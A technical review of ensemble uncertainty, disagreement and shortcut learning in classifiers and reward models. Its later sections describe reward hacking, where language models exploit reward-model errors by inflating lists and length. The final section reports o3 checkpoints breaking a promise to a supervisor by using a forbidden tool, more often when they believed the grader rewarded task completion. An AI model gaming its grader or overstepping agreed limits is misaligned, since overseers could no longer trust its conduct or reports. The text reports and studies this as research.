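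Epistemic calibration also varied with the task. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on simple synthetic data that fitted its assumptions, but it was the second worst calibrated of the second-order methods on small photographs. Two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well on the photographs. The test needs many examples because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of networks in the ensemble. Ten networks with ten intervals each give ten billion possible groups, so Hoarau suggests clustering similar sets of predictions instead.

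An ensemble that is epistemically calibrated on held-out data can still fail under distribution shift. In Case 1, where both features predict the label perfectly in training, an ensemble that uses only the background is calibrated on held-out images because its members are always right and never disagree. In deployment, only half the birds in front of water are waterbirds, but the ensemble still predicts "waterbird" for all of them with zero variance.

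### Where a shortcut appears in the decomposition

A shortcut can be part of the variance, part of the bias or neither. If a pipeline is underspecified and the random seed determines whether the model uses the bird or the background, the shortcut is part of the procedural variance. An ensemble can reveal it, but only on conflict examples, since the models agree on all matched images.

If every run learns the background rule in Case 3, the resulting error is bias. The models all make the same errors on the 5% of training images where the bird and background conflict, so an ensemble shows no disagreement, but comparing the predictions with held-out labels exposes the errors.

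Under structural conflict, as in Case 2, the shortcut adds neither bias nor variance on the training distribution. For an image with a waterbird's appearance and a land background, the best predictor gives 32%, the true probability of a waterbird in the training data, so all of its error is noise. In deployment, the background doesn't help predict the label and the correct probability is 90%, so the same prediction has a squared bias of about a third.

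Jiménez and colleagues list such a shift separately as "distributional uncertainty". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also treats it as a separate epistemic component concerning the model's domain of validity. Retraining on the original data cannot measure this uncertainty, regardless of the number of seeds or samples.

In Case 1, the conflict examples have zero probability in training, so the average error over the training distribution does not include them.

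### Reducible by which data

Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would reduce. Young proves that this definition is incompatible with mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, because mutual information also counts uncertainty that more data of the same kind can never reduce.

In the 0.9-or-0.1 problem, one labelled example from the region where the hidden fact affects the labels lowers the epistemic uncertainty from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, and a second lowers it to 0.12 bits on average.

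More data of the original kind can increase epistemic uncertainty. Young constructed a problem with two hypotheses that fit the training region equally well but give different forecasts outside it from the same data. As the sample grew from 2 to 32 examples, the forecasts diverged and epistemic uncertainty rose by a quarter.

Several researchers have concluded that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" combine separate questions. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) separates the source of an uncertainty from its reducibility, which depends partly on what a practitioner is able and willing to change. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that dividing uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts requires first specifying how the training data arise, and recommends abandoning the aleatoric–epistemic view.

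Wimmer and colleagues mention a proposal to count a shortcut problem as aleatoric if the stable features are unavailable and more of the same data cannot solve it. A developer who reads "aleatoric" as "irreducible" might give up on a problem that a few images from another source would solve. It is safer to state which data would reduce the uncertainty and whether anyone can collect them.

### Uncertainty and predictive multiplicity

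Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models give different predictions for the same input. Ganesh and colleagues compare it with uncertainty by writing both as entropies:

- uncertainty = H(average prediction over all models, weighted by their plausibility given the data);
- multiplicity = H(average prediction over the models in the Rashomon set, weighted in the same way).

The only difference between the two formulas is that the one for multiplicity leaves out models that perform too badly to deploy. Both give the total entropy, so both include noise. If every model in the Rashomon set gives a probability of 0.5, the multiplicity formula returns 1 bit even though the models all agree. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions would correct this. Ganesh and colleagues also give a version based on the variance between models, which doesn't have this problem.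 It is 0 when all the models predict 0.5, and 0.16 when half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1.

They recommend uncertainty measures for deciding which examples to label, and multiplicity measures for studying how a developer's choices affect the outcome. Case 2 shows why someone might need both. With enough data, it is certain which rule is most accurate in training, but a tolerance of five percentage points admits all four rules to the Rashomon set. For an image with a waterbird's appearance and a land background, two of the rules predict "waterbird" and two predict "land bird". More data won't remove this conflict, because it comes from the developer's choice of tolerance.

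"Variance" can be confusing here because papers define it differently. Ganesh and colleagues use it for the effect of changing the dataset and count differences between seeds as multiplicity. Jiménez and colleagues use it for both effects.

### Agreement for different reasons

Models that agree on a prediction can base it on different features. In Case 1, the bird rule and the background rule both label a duck on a lake "waterbird", so the mutual information is zero.

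In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured how often this happens in models that predict credit and insurance risk. For each of three datasets, they trained 100 models that differed only in their seed. They explained predictions for 1,000 people with Shapley values, which estimate a feature's contribution by averaging its effect across combinations of the other features. On a credit-card dataset, the three most influential features or the directions of their effects differed in 51% of comparisons between two models. In 9% of comparisons, at least one of the five most influential features raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other. These figures were 79% and 55% among the best models with varying architectures and settings.

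Some of the disagreement about the top three features is probably trivial, because a tiny change can swap the third and fourth if their values are close. The reversals of direction are less likely to be trivial.

Epistemic uncertainty poorly predicted which explanations would vary. On two of the three datasets, its correlation with agreement between explanations was between −0.17 and 0.23. On the third, the correlation was between −0.34 and −0.58, so explanations tended to agree less when predictions were more uncertain. Brunet and colleagues also show that in linear models, correlated features make contradictory explanations more likely, because a model can shift weight from one feature to the other with little loss of accuracy. A core feature and a cue that occur together in training are correlated in this way.

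*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that this instability carries over to anything a developer does based on an explanation, such as editing a model.

Ensembling can make explanations more consistent. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks with different initial weights for each of five financial datasets. The explanations of two ensembles resembled each other more than those of two single networks. But consistent explanations can still reflect reliance on the wrong features. If most bird classifiers from a pipeline use the background, the explanations of large ensembles will consistently point to the background.

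### Matching the remedy to the source

| Source | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Independent labels for the same input differ | A more informative input, or abstaining |
| Data variance | Predictions change with the training sample | More samples from the same source |
| Procedural variance | Predictions change with the seed | Averaging more runs, or using a stress test to choose one |
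| Bias | Models agree but are wrong on held-out data | A better model class or different regularization |
| No conflict examples in training | A count of the combinations in the data | Labels for the missing combinations |
| Structural conflict | Held-out accuracy falls when the cue is removed from the data and the model is retrained | Training data in which the cue is uninformative, or a model without the cue |

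Adding informative features reduces noise, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it also tends to increase epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model needs more data.

For targeted labelling, developers often choose the inputs with the highest mutual information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* warns that this score only estimates how much uncertainty further data could remove, and that the estimate can be far off. If every model in the ensemble uses the background, the score is zero on conflict examples such as waterbirds on land, so the developer will never choose them for labelling. A developer who suspects that the models rely on the background should request these examples directly.

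*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) recommends using an ensemble of medical models that decides the cases on which its members largely agree and abstains on the rest, which experts then review. In the paper's experiments, this reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy. Larger models also gave fewer conflicting predictions when the extra capacity made them more accurate.

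How well abstaining works depends on whether the models share a shortcut. Suppose that, in Case 1, seven of ten classifiers use the background and three use the bird, and the system answers only when all ten agree. In deployment, it will pass half the images to a person and get all the others right. If all ten use the background, it will answer every time and be wrong on half the images.

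## When disagreement between models reveals a shortcut

Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can be measured without labels, which makes it a convenient way to look for shortcuts, but a low rate of disagreement can mean either that few models learned the shortcut or that nearly all did. Suppose that, in Case 1 of the two-feature example, a share q of training runs learns the background rule and the rest learn the bird rule. Three classifiers from this pipeline disagree on a conflict example with probability 1 − q³ − (1 − q)³. This is 75% if half the runs learn the background rule, 14% if either 5% or 95% do, and zero if all do.

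### An experiment with planted colours

Wimmer and colleagues argue that strong disagreement is still a useful clue. If several models confidently contradict each other, at most one can have learned the true relationship between input and label, so the others must depend on spurious patterns.

They tested this idea on 10,000 handwritten digits in three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. In some versions of the training set they added a colour cue, with red for the first class, green for the second and blue for the third. The colour covered either the whole image or a single pixel in the top left corner, and it appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images.

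They trained an ensemble of three small networks on each version and tested it on ordinary black-and-white images of zeros, a digit none of the networks had seen. They split the entropy of each prediction into its aleatoric part and mutual information, and plotted both for the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence. They also measured accuracy on uncoloured digits from 1 to 9.

| Colour cue | Training images with the cue | Disagreement on zeros | Accuracy on uncoloured digits 1 to 9 |
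|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Varied, rarely complete | 97% |
| Whole image | 50% | Somewhat higher | 95% |
| Whole image | 95% | Near the maximum | 67% |
| Whole image | 100% | Near the maximum | 41% |
| One pixel | 50% | Similar to no cue | 87% |
| One pixel | 95% | Higher, but less than for the whole image | 67% |
| One pixel | 100% | Fell again later in training | 68% |

With the strong whole-image cues, the networks were almost fully confident but chose different classes. Without a cue, they were unsure and disagreed, both to varying degrees.

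The one-pixel cue at 100% is a problem for using disagreement as an alarm. Accuracy without the cue was about as low as it was for the whole-image cue at 95%, but the networks came to agree again as training continued. Wimmer and colleagues call this "a sort of model collapse" and don't explain it.

### What the three networks disagreed about

Independent guessing alone could produce the near-maximal disagreement in the plot. Three confident networks that guessed independently among three classes would all give different answers for 2/9 of the images, or 22%, and the plot shows only the least confident 20%. The paper reports conflict on most test images, but this plot can't confirm that.

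Wimmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with five networks and again found strong disagreement for the whole-image cue. With three classes, the most even split among five networks is 2–2–1, which gives 96% of the maximum mutual information. Independent guesses would produce that split for 37% of images. The comparison with the cue-free task is better evidence, because the researchers selected predictions in the same way for both tasks. It shows that training with the colour cue made the networks much more confident in their conflicting answers.

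The choice of test images matters even more. A zero belongs to none of the three classes, so every answer is wrong. The zeros are also uncoloured, and the networks trained with the cue at 100% had never seen an uncoloured digit. If three networks all rely on colour, random differences in their training may decide their answers when colour is missing. They can therefore disagree even though they share the same shortcut. If the zeros were red, all three would probably answer "1 to 3".

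When models share a shortcut, their disagreement can flag inputs where the cue is missing, but the dangerous inputs are often those where the cue is present and misleading. For example, bird classifiers that all use the background might disagree about a bird on a blank background but agree on the wrong label for a land bird on water.

On uncoloured digits from the three trained classes, disagreement was generally lower but remained high for the whole-image cue at 100%, so the unfamiliar digit does not fully explain the effect. Wimmer and colleagues also accept that ambiguous data can cause disagreement without a shortcut, and that a shortcut causes none if all the models learn the same one.

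### Why separate runs choose the same cue

Models often learn the same shortcut. In the coloured-shape experiments described earlier, Scimeca and colleagues found that three types of network relied on colour over equally predictive features from all ten initializations. They ran the same test on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age each matched the label perfectly. All three types relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. When the researchers removed colour from the matched features for the shapes, the networks relied most on scale, and when they removed ethnicity for the faces, the networks relied most on gender.

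Their explanation is that networks tend to rely on simple cues. They estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest network that could label the training images by that cue with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters could not label the images by orientation that accurately. The networks' reliance on the cues followed the same order, with colour used most and orientation least.

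According to one theory, many more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. To test this, researchers took networks that had learned shape, scale or orientation, disturbed their weights and trained them again on images where all the features indicated the same label. After large enough disturbances, the networks switched to colour. A new seed changes where training starts, but most starting points lead to the same cue. Lim and colleagues found that networks also learn a cue more easily when it is more strongly correlated with the label, which makes separate runs more likely to learn the same one.

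The later ensemble experiments by Scimeca and colleagues provide a larger sample. When the networks were not trained to disagree, all 100 in each ensemble relied mainly on the same cue: colour for the shapes, ethnicity for one set of faces and pale skin for the other. This result implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3% of runs would rely on a different cue. If every network used only its main cue, an ensemble of three would then disagree on at most 9% of the images where the shared cue conflicts with another.

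### Confident agreement on a wrong label

Shared cues also produce shared errors on ordinary photographs. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) trained networks with ten random seeds on CIFAR-10 and tested them on three other collections with the same classes. Each image's confusion score was the entropy of the networks' average prediction, averaged over training.

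Most of the extra errors on the other collections came from images with high scores, so an alarm would have caught many of them. These images often had features common to several classes, such as the white background found behind cars, ships, birds and deer. The errors with low scores came from images with a cue that belongs to one wrong class, which leads every network to the same wrong answer. The networks agreed that planes over the sea were ships, that dogs with pointed ears were cats, and that birds with spread wings against a blue sky were planes.

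Some of the low-score errors were mislabelled images, such as cars labelled "truck", which the networks had classified correctly. Şimşek and colleagues identified the cues by looking at the images without editing them, so they did not establish that the sea caused the networks to answer "ship". Their score is also high when every network is equally unsure, so it doesn't measure only disagreement.

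Disagreement can fall even as errors increase. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. Making the floor slippery raised prediction error to 2.79 times its normal level but lowered disagreement to 0.77 times its normal level. A disagreement alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

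The networks did not use the block's responses to earlier pushes, which were the only sign that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because models that don't represent a change cannot disagree about it. The difference between each prediction and the next real observation did reveal the problem, rising to 2.08 times its normal level.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the models have a common origin. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, compared networks from the same "basin", a region in which blending two networks' weights keeps the loss low, with networks from different basins. Networks from the same basin made the same mistakes more often. Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model often share a basin, so their agreement should count for less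 than agreement between networks trained from scratch.

Developers could respond by training the models to disagree, but this can make them less accurate. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied nearly 600 ensembles and found that this training improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Large networks are right and confident on most inputs. If two of them each give the right label a probability of 0.99, they can hardly become more different unless at least one becomes less accurate. Low disagreement is therefore often a sign of good models. D-BAT reduces the conflict between disagreement and accuracy by encouraging disagreement only on separate, unlabelled images.

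A developer should also check whether disagreement reveals errors that the average prediction doesn't. In the simulations in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a reviewer caught fewer errors when sent the cases with the most disagreement than when sent those whose average prediction had the highest entropy.

### Averaging over different cues

If the models rely on different cues, their errors can cancel. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give an example with two models that classify dogs, cows and camels. In the training data, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. Both models use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses fur color. The table shows their scores for a brown dog on grass.

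| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With three or more classes, two models can both choose the wrong label while their averaged prediction is right. This can't happen with only two classes, because both models would favour the same wrong label. An ensemble of two-class bird classifiers therefore needs at least one correct member for its average to be right.

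Lin and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which matched the digit perfectly in training. In the test images, each patch had an 80% chance of getting a random colour. In a second version, all the patches had the same colour and so formed a single cue.

| Networks averaged | Accuracy with 32 cues | Accuracy with one cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
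| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

Averaging helped with 32 cues because different networks relied on different patches, but it made no difference with one cue. The colour was still correct in 28% of those test images (20% that kept their colour, plus a tenth of the other 80%). That is almost exactly the networks' accuracy, so they seem to have followed the colour and ignored the digit.

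The improvement depends on the cues failing separately. In the chest X-rays, many parts of the image revealed which hospital it came from, and those cues would all become misleading at once at a new hospital. Averaging networks that used different parts would then help much less.

An overconfident model can also make the average wrong. If the fur model's scores were more than twice as large, the average would favour "camel". Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when they averaged the weights, rather than the predictions, of a pretrained image model and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across five altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, mean accuracy was 58.1% for the pretrained model, 53.8% for the fine-tuned model and 63.0% for the weight-averaged model. Fine-tuning with techniques that limit overconfidence raised the weight-averaged model's accuracy to 64.9%.

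### What agreement and disagreement support

A developer who has no labels can see only whether the models agree. Adding labels distinguishes four possible results, each of which needs a different follow-up test.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree and are right | They have learned something that works for this input | Whether they use the core feature or a cue that points the same way | Accuracy on conflict examples |
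| Models agree and are wrong | Their errors have a common cause, or the label is wrong | Whether the cause is a shared cue, missing information or noise | Check the label, then change only the suspected cue |
| Models disagree and their average is right | At least some useful evidence outweighs the errors | Whether any single model uses the core feature | Each model's accuracy on labelled conflict examples |
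| Models disagree and their average is wrong | The models respond differently to this input | Whether they use different cues, share a cue that is missing here, or face an ambiguous input | Add the suspected cue and see whether they now agree |

When the models agree and are wrong, comparing examples with and without the cue, as *UNMASK* does, helps to show whether the cue is responsible. If ten bird classifiers all answer "waterbird" for 40% of land birds on water and 38% of land birds on land, the water explains little of the error. If the second figure is 3% instead, the background is a likely cause, and editing it can establish whether it is.

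For the last row of the table, the developer should add each form of the cue to the image in turn. If three networks disagree about an uncoloured zero but all answer "1 to 3" when it is red, "4 to 6" when it is green and "7 to 9" when it is blue, they share the colour shortcut. If they still disagree, colour doesn't control all of their answers. The developer can then test another cue, or ask several people to label the image independently to find out whether it is ambiguous.

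## Applying the tests in order to reward models

A reward model is a network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes the standard method from 2022, in which developers fine-tune a language model on answers written by people, train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, and use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Newer pipelines run many rounds of this, with either a reward model or another language model as the judge, and add tasks with answers that a program can check.

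Let R(y) be the score of answer y. In the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

1 / (1 + e^−(R(y₁) − R(y₂))).

Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the answer people chose has the higher score.

A language model can earn a higher score by writing better answers or by exploiting the reward model's errors (reward hacking). The reward model's deployment distribution consists of the language model's answers, which training keeps moving towards whatever scores highest. A bird classifier doesn't have this problem because its predictions don't change the birds it is shown.

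### How optimization magnifies a small preference

To limit reward hacking, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output has moved from that of the original model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, build on a known result about this trade-off: the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

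p(y) · e^(R(y)/λ),

where p(y) is the original model's probability. If the reward model overrates an answer by d, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one are too high by a factor of e^(d/λ). The loss of true quality depends on this factor, so it can grow very quickly as developers weaken the penalty.

Even a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly can lead the trained model to use a format far more often than people choose it. Suppose people choose a list over an equally informative paragraph 65.5% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the list should score 0.64 higher. If the original model wrote lists half the time, the ideal trained model would write them 65.5% of the time at λ = 1, 96% at λ = 0.2 and 99.8% at λ = 0.1.

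### Do the preference data link a cue to approval?

The 65.5% comes from real data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection of comparisons used to train many open reward models, for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The jargon figure differs significantly from 50% only if there were about 500 or more such pairs.

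Results differ in other datasets. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found lists in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in a set of conversations with an assistant. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the preferred ones were slightly longer than the rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects further evidence that people tend to choose longer answers, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of their choices.

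Whether length is a cue or part of the core feature depends on the question, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward, one by balancing the data and the other by separating length from quality inside the model. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people favoured the longer answer. The undesirable cue is therefore length that adds nothing to the answer, which is much harder to measure than word count.

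The association between length and reward can also be negative. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models for mathematical reasoning gave longer answers much lower scores. Adding a standard length penalty would make that bias worse.

### Does a given reward model score the cue itself?

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between answer length and score for four recent reward models on the same benchmark. A correction based on a probe for length lowered none of these correlations and raised one from 0.37 to 0.44. The correlations don't establish the model claim, because the longer answers may also have been better.

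Bharadwaj and colleagues used matched answers to separate the two. A language model rewrote an answer to add one of the five features, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting was present in both. They did this for 100 questions per feature and had three people judge each pair. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork data and three commercial language models acting as judges.

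List formatting had the strongest effect: the list version won 89.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the longer version in the length test. But the reward models' choices differed from those of most human judges on only about 13% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists about as often. This is hardly an error if the models are meant to predict what people prefer. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from people's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The jargon result is more convincing, because a vague rewrite loses specific facts. The content therefore does not stay fixed, and the vagueness test shows only that the models misjudge vague answers.

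Jargon had only a slight advantage in the data but a large effect on the scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training amplifies small imbalances. They did not train a reward model on data without the imbalance, so they have not shown that it caused the model to rely on jargon. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports an experiment that did change the training data. Adding a spurious prefix to the data lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points on tests from the same source and by 5.8 points on tests from other sources.

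As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the modified pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 4.7 points for lists and 3.8 for flattery. The increases are unsurprising because every new pair had the feature in the rejected answer, which trains a model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it.

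Scores on a standard benchmark barely changed, but the researchers did not train a language model against the corrected reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that a correction for one cue can fail during such training, because optimization shifts to other cues that remain correlated with approval. It considers flattery and expressed confidence the most likely substitutes after a correction for length.

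### Do equally accurate reward models diverge?

Eisenstein and colleagues applied the retraining protocol to reward models in 2023. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set both the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The table shows their average held-out accuracy as a percentage, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

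| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 (0.3) | 66.7 (0.7) |
| 770 million | 69.3 (0.7) | 68.5 (0.4) |
| 3 billion | 71.4 (0.8) | 69.2 (0.6) |

Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. The language model generates n answers, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. With 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs selected different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. That alone proves little, since several of the 16 answers may have been about equally good.

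The scores that other reward models gave to the winner are better evidence. A model that picks the highest of several imperfect scores tends to overrate its choice, so the other models scored the winner lower, as expected. But models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the winner scored it clearly higher than models from different runs, because they shared some of the same errors from pretraining. This gap remained at 3 billion parameters.

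As the language model trained on Reddit summaries with reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of its output became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Rankings were again less similar between reward models from different pretraining runs.

The pipeline claim is therefore true of these reward models. Held-out accuracy could not show which of the 25 would give reliable scores once a language model was optimized against it. As with BERT, changing only the fine-tuning seed would show just part of this variation.

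Some differences between equally accurate reward models don't matter. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question doesn't change any predictions or rankings. Eisenstein and colleagues had to remove this arbitrary offset before combining models, because the median or minimum of several scores is meaningless if each model has a different zero point. They added a small penalty that keeps the average score in each pair of answers close to zero.

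### Does their disagreement flag the bad answers?

If reward models make different errors, an ensemble should help, and wide disagreement should be a warning. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, the selected summary beat the original language model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining seed.

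These figures use the plain average of the five scores. The researchers also tried subtracting their standard deviation from the average, which penalises answers on which the models disagree. This did slightly better for the smaller models on Reddit summaries, but elsewhere the plain average was usually the best method or close to it, so accounting for disagreement added little.

A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged those comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more reward hacking in the models trained with reinforcement learning, whose rated quality fell as they moved further from the original model.

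The researchers then looked for changes in the language models' output that the ensembles had failed to prevent, and found five:

- In assistant conversations, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest sequence they copied from the post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter.
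- Those summaries also left out more numbers.

Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the training data, but the reward models favoured them. Similarly, Pfau and colleagues' skin-cancer network seemed to treat ink as a sign of melanoma without support from the data. The share of lists reached about 50% with three of the five reward models and also with the ensemble, so including the other two did not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves answers so far from the training data that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

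### What averaging leaves behind

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. Suppose that, across the possible answers to a question, each reward model's error has variance 1 and any two models' errors have correlation r. The error in the average of n models then has variance

r + (1 − r)/n.

Their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is (1 − r)(1 − 1/n). The two quantities add up to 1, so any error that doesn't remain in the average shows up as disagreement.

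| Reward models | Error variance, r = 0.6 | Disagreement, r = 0.6 | Error variance, r = 0.2 | Disagreement, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Five models with r = 0.6 are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, while five with r = 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8. Separate pretraining runs help if they lower r, but adding more models from the same run soon stops helping. The ensemble whose models disagree less also has the larger remaining error, contrary to what a developer who trusts agreement would expect.

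Averaging more reward models does not reduce an error that they all share. If every model overrates lists by 1 point, their average does too. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the scores alone, because the scores would be the same whether lists were really 1 point better or every model overrated them by 1 point. Detecting it requires outside evidence of quality, such as a person's judgement or a program that checks the answer.

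Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes the remaining error more harmful. If the errors are normally distributed with variance v, the score of the answer chosen from K candidates overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, not counting any error shared equally by all answers to the question. For a single reward model with v = 1 and 16 candidates, this limit is 2.35. Averaging five models with r = 0.6 lowers it to 1.94, but with 64 candidates it rises to 2.38. Searching four times as many answers can therefore cancel the benefit of the ensemble.

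Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for reinforcement learning. They treat the reward models as independent draws from a pipeline and prove that, as the number of reward models n grows, a language model trained on their average reward approaches one trained on the pipeline's expected reward. The expected difference in true quality between the two language models shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the pipeline is unbiased, its expected reward is the true reward, and a large enough ensemble removes reward hacking. If the pipeline is biased, the ensemble's average converges to the biased expected reward.

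However, the theorem is not very informative for an ensemble of five, because its worst-case constant is e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest possible score. With M = 1 and λ = 0.2, the constant is about 110,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

Afrin and Shihab ran a small-scale test of reward model ensembles. A small language model generated 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The ensemble's success rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than that of single models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Neither using the lowest of the five scores nor penalising disagreement was clearly better than using the plain average.

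In a separate test, they estimated that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They measured each model's error against another learned judge. Noise in that judge cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all four models, so it would make the estimate too low. Errors the judge shares with the four models would make it too high. Two outside measures of quality with independent errors would solve this, but these are hard to find. In their experiments, two learned judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

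For the knowledge claim, disagreement among reward models is therefore a poor substitute for asking people. A developer who wants to know whether lists are really better should ask people to compare the trained model's own answers, including those on which all the reward models agree.

### When the trained model sides with its grader

The trained language model can learn its own shortcut. For this shortcut, the core feature is what developers and users want, and the cue is what the grader (whatever process scores the model's output) rewards. As long as the two match, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves just like one that does what developers and users want.

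*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents describe a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who insist on finishing the task at all costs. This is a matched-input test with a belief as the cue. The researchers use fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

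The documents have to describe both sides. In early trials they described only one side, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that changed its behaviour might therefore have been trying to please its users.

The main experiment used saved versions, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

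| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without invented documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. Most of its change in behaviour therefore came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues ran the same test on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader, users, company leaders and European law against one another in pairs. Across 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence relative to each of the others grew during training. Relative influence changed much less in pairs without the grader, so better absorption alone is unlikely to explain the result.

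They also tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or leaders. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's training. A bias in the method towards the grader would produce the same result, though it would not by itself explain why the effect grew during the o3 run.

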